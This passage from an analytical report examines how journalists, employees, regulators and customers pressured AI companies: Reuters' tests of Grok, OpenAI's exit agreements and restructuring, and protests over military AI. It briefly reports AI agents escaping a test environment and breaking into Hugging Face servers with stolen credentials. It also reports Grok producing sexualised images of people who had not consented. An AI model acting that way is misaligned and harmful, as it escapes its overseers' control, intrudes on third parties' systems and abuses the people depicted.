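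Reuters' *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times* describes the most careful test. Nine reporters, six men and three women, gave the Grok chatbot clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. They often added that the person had not consented. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced the images for 45 of 55 prompts, or 82%. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had warned that the person was especially vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same prompts every time.

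Reuters repeated the exercise on 27–28 January with 43 prompts, and Grok produced images for 29 of them, or 67%. That might reflect an unannounced improvement, but a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in ten even if xAI had changed nothing. The reporters wrote their prompts to test Grok's limits, so neither percentage measures the failure rate for ordinary users. They also didn't ask for full nudity.

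X may not have literally broken its promise, which was to stop "the Grok account on X" from making these edits. That wording leaves out the Grok app, the website and perhaps even the Grok tab inside X, though few people reading the announcement would have noticed. Of the five levels of change, X reached a working product change for the public account but hardly got past an announcement for the rest of Grok.

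The restrictions also did not remove pictures already online. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still on X, according to South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*.

### xAI's defence

Musk wrote on 14 January that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok. He added that Grok made pictures only when users asked, that it refused anything illegal, and that hostile hacks sometimes had unexpected results (ForkLog, 2026). xAI answered many reporters' questions with the message "Legacy Media Lies".

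Musk's statement about naked children is narrower than the accusation, since Bouchaud's sample from X contained 30 images of girls and young women, some very young, mostly in bikinis or transparent clothes. His point about users is stronger, because they are responsible for what they request, and Britain moved that month to make creating such images a crime. But AI Forensics found that plain requests were enough to produce the images, without any hacking.

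*States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI* (Rankin, 2026) reports that the company, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, said in November that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. It took two weeks to act after the New Year surge, which is quick compared with the other companies' responses to lawsuits, but eight months if counted from May 2025.

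### The investigations since January

X's quick concession seems to have eased some of the pressure on it, and governments lose leverage when they accept a promise before testing the product. Ofcom called the second restriction "a welcome development", and Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks while outsiders were still getting sexualised images from the chatbot. heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X* reported that the European Commission opened its investigation on 26 January but saw no need for immediate measures, because X had been adjusting its filters.

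Neither Ofcom nor the Commission has reached a decision, and the Commission's investigation was still open on 3 December 2026. The Commission is examining whether X assessed the risks of Grok before adding it (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). X has a weak case on that point because none of its three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, according to Vergnolle.

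Ofcom spent February and March testing X and Grok with its own accounts. In October it narrowed its case to illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had found that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age, and X fixed this immediately when Ofcom raised it. Ofcom's intervention almost certainly caused that change, but the fault was unrelated to the Grok images.

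French prosecutors also searched X's Paris offices in February, and in June Canada's privacy commissioner found that Grok had violated Canadian law. Three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI in March, and a British member of parliament sued in June. By the end of 2025, SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses, but *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reports that only part of this was for complaints about Grok's images.

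On 23 November 2026, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX and its subsidiaries under consumer protection law. Virginia alleges that Musk chose sexual content to make Grok stand out and that the company removed standard safeguards to attract users, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). If discovery supports this, the January restrictions went against the company's business plan, and it would be very hard to argue that xAI would have introduced them without outside pressure.

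By 19 March, only paying subscribers could use Grok's image tool on the app and website. But Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women in June, according to International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect at the start of December. Because the ban is part of the law on AI products, it should also cover the app and website, which the Digital Services Act does not. Reporters could check by rerunning the Reuters prompts from inside the EU.

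## OpenAI's exit agreements and its restructuring

Reporters could test Grok themselves, but when a company's models are unreleased, the public depends on staff who feel free to report problems and directors who will put safety ahead of profit. OpenAI faced disputes over both. In 2024, a leak exposed contracts that stopped former staff from criticising the company. In 2025, campaigners and two states fought a plan to remove the business from its nonprofit's control.

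### The exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or even admit that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then spoke out, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many people that was worth millions of dollars (Vox, quoted in Willison 2024).

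The following Wednesday, Vox published details from hundreds of pages of leaked documents. In one letter, OpenAI told departing employees to sign within 60 days or lose their equity. In two cases the paperwork expired after seven days, and when the employees asked for more time, the company warned them that not signing could affect their equity. One man refused to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then told him that unless he signed, he couldn't take part in future tender offers, which are occasional chances for shareholders in a private company to sell their shares. He would have kept his shares but might have had no way to sell them.

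OpenAI gave way within six days of the first report. On Saturday Sam Altman apologised, said he hadn't known about the threat to equity and promised that the company would never carry it out. On Wednesday executives answered questions at a staff meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The same day, OpenAI told Vox that it was dropping the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers. On Thursday it told former staff in a message, quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the ban on criticism, except where the company had promised not to criticise them in return.

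The leak almost certainly caused the reversal. The threat to equity had been in place since 2019. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company had noticed the problem about a month earlier, which would mean a fix was already coming. But Vox saw emails from that spring in which OpenAI was still pressing people to sign. OpenAI also conceded more as more came out. Altman's apology on Saturday dealt only with equity, and the company kept the ban on criticism until Wednesday, by which time Vox had the documents. Kwon had signed one of the letters, and Altman had signed the 2023 incorporation papers that let the company cancel equity. They may not have read what they signed, but their signatures made it hard to treat the policy as someone else's mistake.

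OpenAI also lost little by backing down. It said it had never cancelled anyone's equity, so dropping the threat didn't cost it any money. The angriest people were its own employees, who could expect to face the same paperwork when they left.

Most former staff received a written release, so the change went well beyond an announcement. But some people who had left before 2019 had to ask for theirs. One former employee was released from the ban on criticism but not from the ban on mentioning the agreement, and had to write back for permission to talk about it. OpenAI didn't promise to let critics sell their shares, and said only that it didn't expect its past practice to change. Its ordinary confidentiality rules also stayed in force. These may silence more people than the exit agreements did, because most serious criticism of a company's safety work draws on confidential information.

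### A right to warn

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after the reversal, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Eleven of them had worked at OpenAI, and six of those signed anonymously, including all four who still worked there.

They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their models and have little obligation to share it. Laws that protect whistleblowers mostly cover people who report crimes, while much of what worried the signatories was legal. They asked companies to accept four principles:

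- no agreements that ban criticism over risks, and no punishing critics through their equity
- an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body
- freedom to raise concerns in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets
- no retaliation against staff who share confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

OpenAI had already granted most of the first. The last was the hardest to grant because it would require a company to tolerate some leaks, and no frontier AI company is known to have accepted it.

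### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI's treatment of three safety researchers is a good test of how far the 2024 change went. In July 2026 the company revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated at OpenAI's request and published its report in late August. On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

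The three replied on 8 October with an open letter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that they denied mishandling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides in more detail. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure AI models can still be monitored, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. OpenAI answered the next day that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.

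Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule while doing what they thought their work required. The key question is whether OpenAI would have fired someone for the same breach if the information had been commercial gossip rather than evidence for a safety investigation. Outsiders can't yet tell, because OpenAI hasn't published what it thinks the three researchers shared, and the researchers have an obvious interest in presenting their conduct well.

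The 2024 concession held in a narrow sense. The three researchers accused OpenAI publicly, under their own names, within days of the news, and there is no sign that the company threatened their vested equity. But the concession protected only people who had already left. A researcher who still works at OpenAI can lose a salary and any equity that hasn't vested. The three wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If they are right, the dismissals may now discourage criticism much as the exit agreements did, but without a contract clause that a reporter could expose.

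### The plan to free the business

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, but the nonprofit controlled the subsidiary and investors' profits were capped.

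In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The new company would run the business, and the nonprofit would own some of the company's shares and pay for charitable work in areas such as health and education.

This would have changed who could hold OpenAI to its mission. The nonprofit's directors had a legal duty to the public, which a state attorney general could enforce. Only shareholders can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit against its public mission, and shareholders seldom object when a company favors profit.

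| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February and August 2024 | Elon Musk sues OpenAI, first in a state court and then in a federal one |
| 9 October 2024 | Delaware's attorney general opens a review |
| 27 December 2024 | OpenAI publishes its plan |
| 9 April 2025 | Nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petition California's attorney general |
| 17 April 2025 | More than 30 experts and former staff write to both attorneys general, and publish the letter six days later |
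| 5 May 2025 | OpenAI announces that the nonprofit will stay in control |
| 4 August 2025 | More than 100 people and groups ask OpenAI to explain the new plan |
| 27–28 October 2025 | Both attorneys general agree not to object |
| 18 May 2026 | A jury rejects Musk's claims |

The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Joseph Stiglitz signed the April letter, according to Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure*. Nine of the signatories had worked at OpenAI (Goldman, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*).

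### Musk's suit

Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and given it about $44 million, argued that the company had broken the terms of those gifts by putting profit first. By then he also owned a competitor, xAI. OpenAI countersued, accusing him of trying to slow it down.

Twelve former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Musk's case. Fortune (2025) reports that one of them, Todor Markov, who had moved to Anthropic, another competitor, accused Altman of lying to staff about how much Altman had known of the company's practices. Markov's declaration shows that he meant the exit agreements. The dispute over those agreements was therefore also evidence in the dispute over the restructuring, because it gave former staff a reason to doubt that OpenAI would keep its promises without legal control.

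Musk's suit failed. In early 2025 the judge called his claim of irreparable harm a stretch, and the court didn't stop the restructuring. California's attorney general declined to join the case, and OpenAI used the case to subpoena several nonprofits that had criticised the company. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

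Musk may still have influenced the outcome in another way. In February 2025 he led an unsolicited bid to buy control of OpenAI. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by the organisers of the April letter, cites in a footnote a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI was then considering giving the nonprofit special voting powers, possibly to fend off a takeover. So months before it dropped the original plan, OpenAI had its own reason to leave the nonprofit some power over the board.

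### Why OpenAI needed the two states

Fortune (2025) reported that Altman told employees OpenAI had reversed course in May 2025 after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice similarly wrote in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) that OpenAI changed its plan "after engagement and prompting" by the two offices. OpenAI and the officials both had reasons to give this account, since OpenAI still needed the states' agreement and elected officials like to take credit. But companies rarely admit that outsiders changed their minds, and the officials' powers make the account easy to believe.

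Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, legally represents the people a Delaware nonprofit is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case is everyone. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets in the state. Either could have gone to court to block the restructuring. Jennings hired outside lawyers and an investment bank to examine the plan, and OpenAI had to give both offices the information they relied on, access that no campaigner could get.

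An objection from the officials could also have cost OpenAI a lot of money, because half of a $40 billion investment led by SoftBank, a Japanese investor, depended on the restructuring. If an objection had, say, a 10% chance of costing OpenAI that $20 billion, the expected loss was $2 billion. Leaving the nonprofit with a veto over unsafe releases costs nothing until someone uses it. OpenAI also couldn't wait for the officials' opposition to fade, as companies often can with a boycott, because it needed their agreement to complete the deal.

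A petition does not have this force on its own. When the nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta, OpenAI replied to him at length. Its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) argued that the petitioners had serious misconceptions about its plans. OpenAI might well have ignored the same text if they had posted it online without sending it to anyone who could block the deal.

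The attorneys general very likely caused the reversal. The campaigners probably improved the terms, but the evidence for that is weaker. Jennings opened her review in response to news reports six months before the April letters, so the letters can't have prompted it. In their open letter, Not For Private Gain (2025), the experts and former staff told the two officials that the plan would end the officials' own power to protect the public, which was a good argument to put to them. The letter also listed six safeguards at risk, and several of them appeared in the final agreements. However, all six came from OpenAI's own public statements, so the states' lawyers could have found them unaided.

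### What the campaigners got

In the April letter, the signatories asked the attorneys general to make OpenAI explain how the plan served its mission, and to stop the restructuring so that the nonprofit kept control. The restructuring went ahead in a different form. The table draws mainly on the campaigners' own comparison.

| What they wanted to keep | Plan of December 2024 | Agreements of October 2025 |
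|---|---|---|
| Mission ahead of profit | No | Only in decisions about safety and security |
| Nonprofit control of the business | No | The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can block unsafe releases, but doesn't manage the business |
| Oversight by the attorneys general | None over the business | Covers the nonprofit's remaining powers and the agreed terms |
| A board with a majority of independent directors | Not required | Required, but the board decides who counts as independent |
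| A promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that nears AGI first, and to help it | Not mentioned | Kept as a published principle, but not legally binding on the company |
| Capped profits for investors | Not mentioned | Refused, though the nonprofit got 26% of the company and a right to more shares if its value rises tenfold |
| Nonprofit control of AGI itself | Not mentioned | Refused |

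The main safety terms of OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) concern the Safety and Security Committee, a group of the nonprofit's directors. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can't sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings. When deciding safety questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests. Senior executives must be available to meet the attorney general's staff every quarter, and the nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's mission or control. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

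Other terms are looser. OpenAI promised to "continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to teenagers, less than two months after the two attorneys general had written to it about deaths linked to ChatGPT. Unlike Meta's settlement, which sets hours and percentages, this clause contains no measurable requirement, so the state would struggle to prove a violation.

Whether the campaign succeeded depends on what the outcome is compared with. The campaign won a lot relative to the December plan, and its organisers called the outcome a substantial improvement, but the public lost ground relative to the structure OpenAI already had, in which the nonprofit controlled the whole business. The nonprofit's board had already given the committee the power to halt a release in September 2024, and the states made sure the committee kept it. Both comparisons matter because a company can make almost any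 compromise look generous by first proposing something extreme.

The biggest weakness is the nonprofit's limited independence. When the deal closed, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board, and the agreements require only one more nonprofit director to be off that board within a year. The same people must seek profit as company directors and decide, as nonprofit directors, whether to veto the result. Shareholders can also remove up to a third of the company's directors in a year by a two-thirds vote, so a director who puts the mission first too often could lose their seat. The nonprofit's right to extra shares rewards it for fast growth, which could make it reluctant to delay a model. San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* reports that CalMatters, a Californian news organisation, asked OpenAI how it would keep the nonprofit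 independent and got no reply.

### Whether the safety committee has used its powers

OpenAI created the committee in late May 2024, days after it withdrew the exit agreements. VentureBeat described the committee as the company's attempt to address safety concerns on its own terms, after the two leaders of its team for controlling highly capable AI left.

There is no public evidence that the committee has ever blocked a release. The closest known case was in September 2026, when OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The committee may have insisted on this, or managers may have decided it themselves. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in only two months earlier and had just begun its second training pause of the summer, so it had good reason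 to be careful even without a veto.

The committee has not publicly vetoed a release, but it may still have influence. Managers may withhold a model they expect it to reject, or add a safeguard when it asks. However, a committee that approved everything would look the same from outside. The campaigners wanted the attorneys general to require written records of how the committee decides on important releases. The document that defines the committee's powers was still secret when the deal closed. The two states may know more than the public does from their regular meetings with OpenAI.

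The committee also depends on other people's work, since its part-time directors can't test a model themselves. The campaigners urged OpenAI to give it full-time staff and outside experts. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

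The three dismissed researchers addressed their letter to the committee, among others. The committee's response would test its independence better than withholding a model would, because OpenAI's managers have already taken a position in this dispute.

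## Protest over military use at Google and OpenAI

The researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had disagreed with the company over how to handle its own models. Employees of AI companies have also fought over who may use the models, and their longest fight has been over military use. In 2018 Google's staff got the company to give up a Pentagon contract and promise not to build AI for weapons. That voluntary promise lasted until February 2025, when Google dropped it.

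### Project Maven and the weapons pledge

In September 2017 Google agreed to supply AI tools for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that analysed drone footage. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter against the contract and at least a dozen resigned, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Google's parent company then employed about 85,000 people, so roughly one in 20 had signed. The signatories wanted Google to cancel the contract and adopt a policy of never building warfare technology. In the letter, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre republished, they warned that Maven would damage Google's "ability to compete for talent".

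Google managers first defended the work on Maven as "non-offensive". Fortune (2018) reported that in April 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company was drafting ethical principles and would not take on similar projects until they were ready. On 1 June she announced that Google would let the Maven contract expire in March 2019.

The protest very probably caused Google's decision to stop. Greene pointed out that the contract had always been for 18 months, so Google might have stopped anyway. That seems unlikely, because Google was trying hard to sell cloud services to the government, and a company in that position doesn't usually turn down follow-on work. The decision cost Google little, since the contract was worth only a few million dollars and Google continued the work for nine more months.

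The principles Google published that June ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". They still allowed military work in areas such as cybersecurity, training and recruitment, so the employees got less than the ban on warfare technology they had asked for.

The pledge had some effect on Google's conduct. In October 2018 the company withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the required security certifications, so it might have lost anyway. Other companies, including Palantir, took over the work on Maven, so the drone analysis continued.

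### Project Nimbus and the end of the pledge

In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a contract to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government, including its military. Gadget Review's *Google DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Over Military AI Contracts* puts the contract's value at $1.2 billion. That October, more than 90 Google employees and 300 Amazon employees signed an anonymous letter against it. Google kept the contract and said Nimbus was not aimed at weapons or intelligence work, which would make it compatible with the 2018 pledge.

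Pi and colleagues cite the Nimbus protest as a case of employees objecting before any immediate harm. Such protests usually do worse, but the Maven protesters won even though most of their objections also concerned future harm. The cost of giving in probably mattered more, because Nimbus was worth far more than Maven.

Google also became less tolerant of protest. In 2018 it had responded to the petition with staff meetings. In April 2024 it dismissed about 50 people after employees held sit-ins against Nimbus at offices in New York and California. Google said they had disrupted their colleagues' work, while the organisers said some had only been watching. The two responses aren't strictly comparable, because a sit-in is more disruptive than a petition, but employees considering another protest would have noticed the dismissals.

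In February 2025 Google removed the exclusions for weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. Google's *Responsible AI* explained that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that competition for leadership in it was global, and that companies and democratic governments should work together to support national security. Under the revised principles, managers themselves judge whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its risks.

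The pledge had lasted six years and eight months. Google could end it with a blog post because the employees had won a company policy, not a contract or court order. Meta, by contrast, can't unilaterally withdraw from its settlement with the states.

Google may have kept some of its earlier restraint on military work. In February 2026 it pulled out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build drone swarms that obey voice commands. Its official reason was a lack of resources, but records reviewed by Bloomberg showed that the decision followed an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*.

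### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

By early 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The talks collapsed on 27 February. The government cancelled Anthropic's contracts and said it would label the company a "supply-chain risk", a term it had previously applied only to foreign companies.

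That same day, Sam Altman had said OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). Within hours of the collapse, he announced that OpenAI had made its own deal.

The two main protests against the Pentagon deal both started before it. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees had already signed a joint letter supporting Anthropic's limits. The total later reached nearly 900, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026). A boycott called QuitGPT had been running since at least mid-February over political donations by OpenAI's executives and the use of OpenAI's technology by US immigration authorities (Financial News' *ChatGPT boycott spreads in the U.S* (2026)), and the deal gave it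 a much bigger cause. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on hardware and robotics, resigned over the deal.

On Saturday OpenAI published extracts from the contract and said it had more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified work. By Monday the company was changing the contract, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Altman had gone to Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to rework it. Altman told employees that the company "shouldn't have rushed" and that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". He said publicly that OpenAI wanted to make its position especially clear because there had been so much focus on Americans' civil liberties.

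The backlash almost certainly caused the amendment. OpenAI had only just negotiated the first version and had publicly defended it two days before the amendment. It is harder to say whose objections mattered most. Users and employees probably prompted OpenAI to reopen the talks, but the new wording addresses a more technical criticism about data the government buys.

### What the amendment changed

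The table compares the wording in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). "Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the defence department.

| | First version, 28 February | After the amendment of 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | "All lawful purposes" | Unchanged |
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information | No intentional domestic surveillance |
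| Personal data bought from companies | Not mentioned | Covered by the ban on deliberate tracking and monitoring |
| The National Security Agency and other military intelligence agencies | Not excluded | Excluded unless they make a new agreement, according to OpenAI |
| Autonomous weapons | The system can't direct them independently where law or policy requires human control | Unchanged |

The change on purchased data matters because American agencies can buy people's locations, browsing records and financial details from data brokers, often without a warrant. An AI model could combine these scattered records into a detailed picture of someone's life. The first version restricted only the handling of "private information", which might not include data that anyone can buy.

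Critics doubted that the new terms would bind the Pentagon. The ban begins with the phrase "consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer could argue that it forbids only what the law already forbids. That reading is harder to defend because the ban also mentions purchased data, which is generally legal to buy. But the ban covers only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking, so an agency that collected Americans' messages while investigating foreigners could say it had done neither. The new clauses that OpenAI published do not exclude the National Security Agency. OpenAI says only that the department "affirmed" this exclusion.

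OpenAI replied that it didn't rely on the contract's wording alone. It runs the models on its own cloud system, controls the safety filters and has security-cleared staff involved, so it could detect or block a forbidden use without going to court. It could also end the contract if the government violated the terms. The filters are a safeguard if OpenAI keeps control of them. The threat to end the contract is less convincing, because the government had just shown with Anthropic how it might treat a company that refused its terms.

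OpenAI also said that the contract fixes the rules on surveillance and weapons as they stood when it was signed, so a later change in the law wouldn't loosen them. The published extracts only partly support this, because they cite one weapons directive by date but elsewhere refer to law and policy in general. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but doesn't ban autonomous weapons.

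Axios reported on 3 March that the two sides had not yet formally signed the amendment. Of the five levels of change, the amendment reached a written rule at most. Outsiders can't test the models on a classified network as reporters tested Grok, so they can't tell whether the Pentagon has changed how it uses them.

### What the boycott cost OpenAI

In the initial reaction on 28 February, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app nearly quadrupled in a day and one-star reviews rose almost ninefold, according to Lee (2026) in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, an analysis by the market research firm Sensor Tower. Lee doesn't give the number of uninstalls, so the increase may have been too small to do much harm. ChatGPT's daily American users fell by 13% that Saturday and 5% on Sunday, but much of this may have been the usual weekend dip, because the total was only 2% lower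 than a week earlier.

The boycott's effect also looks modest against the longer trend. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), which covers the seven leading chatbot apps in the United States, shows that ChatGPT's share of their daily users fell from 57% in August 2025 to 42% in February. The share fell by an average of 2.5 percentage points a month, and nearly all of that decline came before the deal. In March it fell by a further 3.3 points, to 38.7%. If the earlier decline would have continued at the same pace, less than one point of the March fall was additional to that trend.

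Anthropic gained more than OpenAI lost. Its chatbot, Claude, rose from about 4% of daily users in February to 10% in March. Apptopia attributed Claude's growth in February mainly to a better product and advertising. Those had been raising its share much more slowly, so the publicity over Anthropic's refusal probably explains a good part of the jump in March. Many of the new customers seem to have stayed. Credit-card data showed the number of people paying for Claude still rising in mid-May, according to The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026). ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users that month.

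QuitGPT claimed more than 2.5 million participants, a figure that includes people who only pledged to stop using ChatGPT or shared the campaign on social media (FOX 4, *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*). ChatGPT had about 50 million paying subscribers in February (Willison, *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*), so OpenAI would have lost about 5% of them even if every participant had cancelled a paid plan.

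The one-year contract OpenAI won from the Pentagon in June 2025 was worth up to $200 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026). At $20 a month, OpenAI would lose that much in a year if about 830,000 subscribers cancelled. No public figure shows how many did, but a boycott can matter without being that large. Altman agreed to the changes after a single weekend, too soon to know the final cost, so he was probably reacting to the publicity and the fear that the backlash would grow. This fits King's finding that boycotts succeed more through media attention than through lost sales.

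The organisers didn't get everything they wanted. They had also demanded that OpenAI's executives stop donating to Trump and to big tech's political funds, and that the company refuse to let its AI power lethal autonomous weapons. The amendment did not change the weapons clause.

### Google's classified deal

On 27 April 2026, more than 580 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice-presidents, asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified military work. This time Google didn't back down. The next day it confirmed that it had signed a classified deal for "any lawful government purpose", and it said it was proud to support national security.

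Google's terms appear weaker than OpenAI's. They state that Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, which experts read as advice the Pentagon can ignore. Google must also adjust its safety filters if the government asks. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI said that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee some protection against mass surveillance and that Google's did not. He added that unpublished parts of OpenAI's contract might undermine that guarantee. Still, the comparison suggests that the backlash against OpenAI helped secure stricter terms, since Google faced less public anger and accepted looser ones.

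The method that worked in 2018 failed in 2026 partly because fewer people took part. The letter eventually drew around 1,000 signatures, about 0.5% of Google's roughly 190,000 employees, whereas about 5% of a smaller workforce had signed the Maven letter. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues hadn't heard of the deal. A former employee who had resigned over Maven said that Google had since shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and that layoffs across the industry had weakened workers' bargaining power. A third of the first 580 signatories stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation.

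The 2026 contract was also harder to oppose than Maven, which was a single project with a purpose that was easy to describe. The new deal gives the Pentagon access to a general-purpose model on networks that Google can't see into, so employees can't point to a particular use and ask the company to stop it.

Above all, Google had more to lose by refusing than it did in 2018, when it gave up a few million dollars. By 2026 the Pentagon had ordered its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products, and OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had all accepted terms similar to Google's. If Google had refused, it would have risked the same treatment as Anthropic while its rivals took the work. Google's exit from the drone contest fits this explanation, because it gave up only the chance of a prize.

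### Scarce employees and mobile customers

Employees have more power over a company when it can't easily replace them and they have somewhere better to go. In 2018 both were true of many Google engineers. By 2026 leading AI researchers were still scarce, but ordinary engineers were much less so. Most of the large companies that might hire a protester had also signed deals with the Pentagon. Anthropic was an exception, but it could hire only a limited number of people.

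Customers can leave far more easily. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed 69 paying ChatGPT users about what they would do if the price rose by 25%. About 20% said they would switch to a competitor, and another 14.5% said they would stop using AI tools. The survey was small and the question hypothetical, and people may react differently to a military contract than to a higher bill. But the answers suggest that many subscribers don't feel tied to ChatGPT.

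Customers have a harder time knowing which product to switch to. Euronews (2026) reported that in early March QuitGPT was recommending Google's Gemini as one of the alternatives to ChatGPT. Eight weeks later Google signed its own deal with the Pentagon. Customers also have less power over Google, which earns most of its money from advertising and builds Gemini into Android phones and its search engine.

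Google employees won the bigger concession, an end to one contract and a pledge that lasted for years, but they did so when Google had little to lose by agreeing. OpenAI's critics got a quicker but narrower change, with customers, employees and legal experts all applying pressure at once. These cases are too few to establish which group has more influence in general, but they suggest that employees are better placed to ask for specific limits, because they know the technology, and that customers can make a company act quickly.

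Some of DeepMind's British employees have since tried to gain more lasting power by unionising. Their bid covers about 1,000 people in London, and their demands include restoring the weapons pledge and ending the use of Google's AI by the US and Israeli militaries. In May 2026 Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through Acas, Britain's conciliation service, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*. The employees can still seek recognition through a legal process, but even if they win it, British law would require Google to negotiate with them only over pay, hours and holidays, not its military customers.

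## Demands to stop building more powerful models

Some campaigners want Google and its rivals to stop building more powerful models, because they fear that people will lose control of them or use them to cause a catastrophe. Few demands would cost an AI company more, and no company has agreed to this one. But OpenAI halted some of its most advanced training in July and September 2026. In November, four nonprofits asked a Californian court to order five companies to stop.

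### Letters, marches and hunger strikes

The Future of Life Institute published its pause letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The table compares it with later campaigns.

| Campaign | Demand | Size | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|---|
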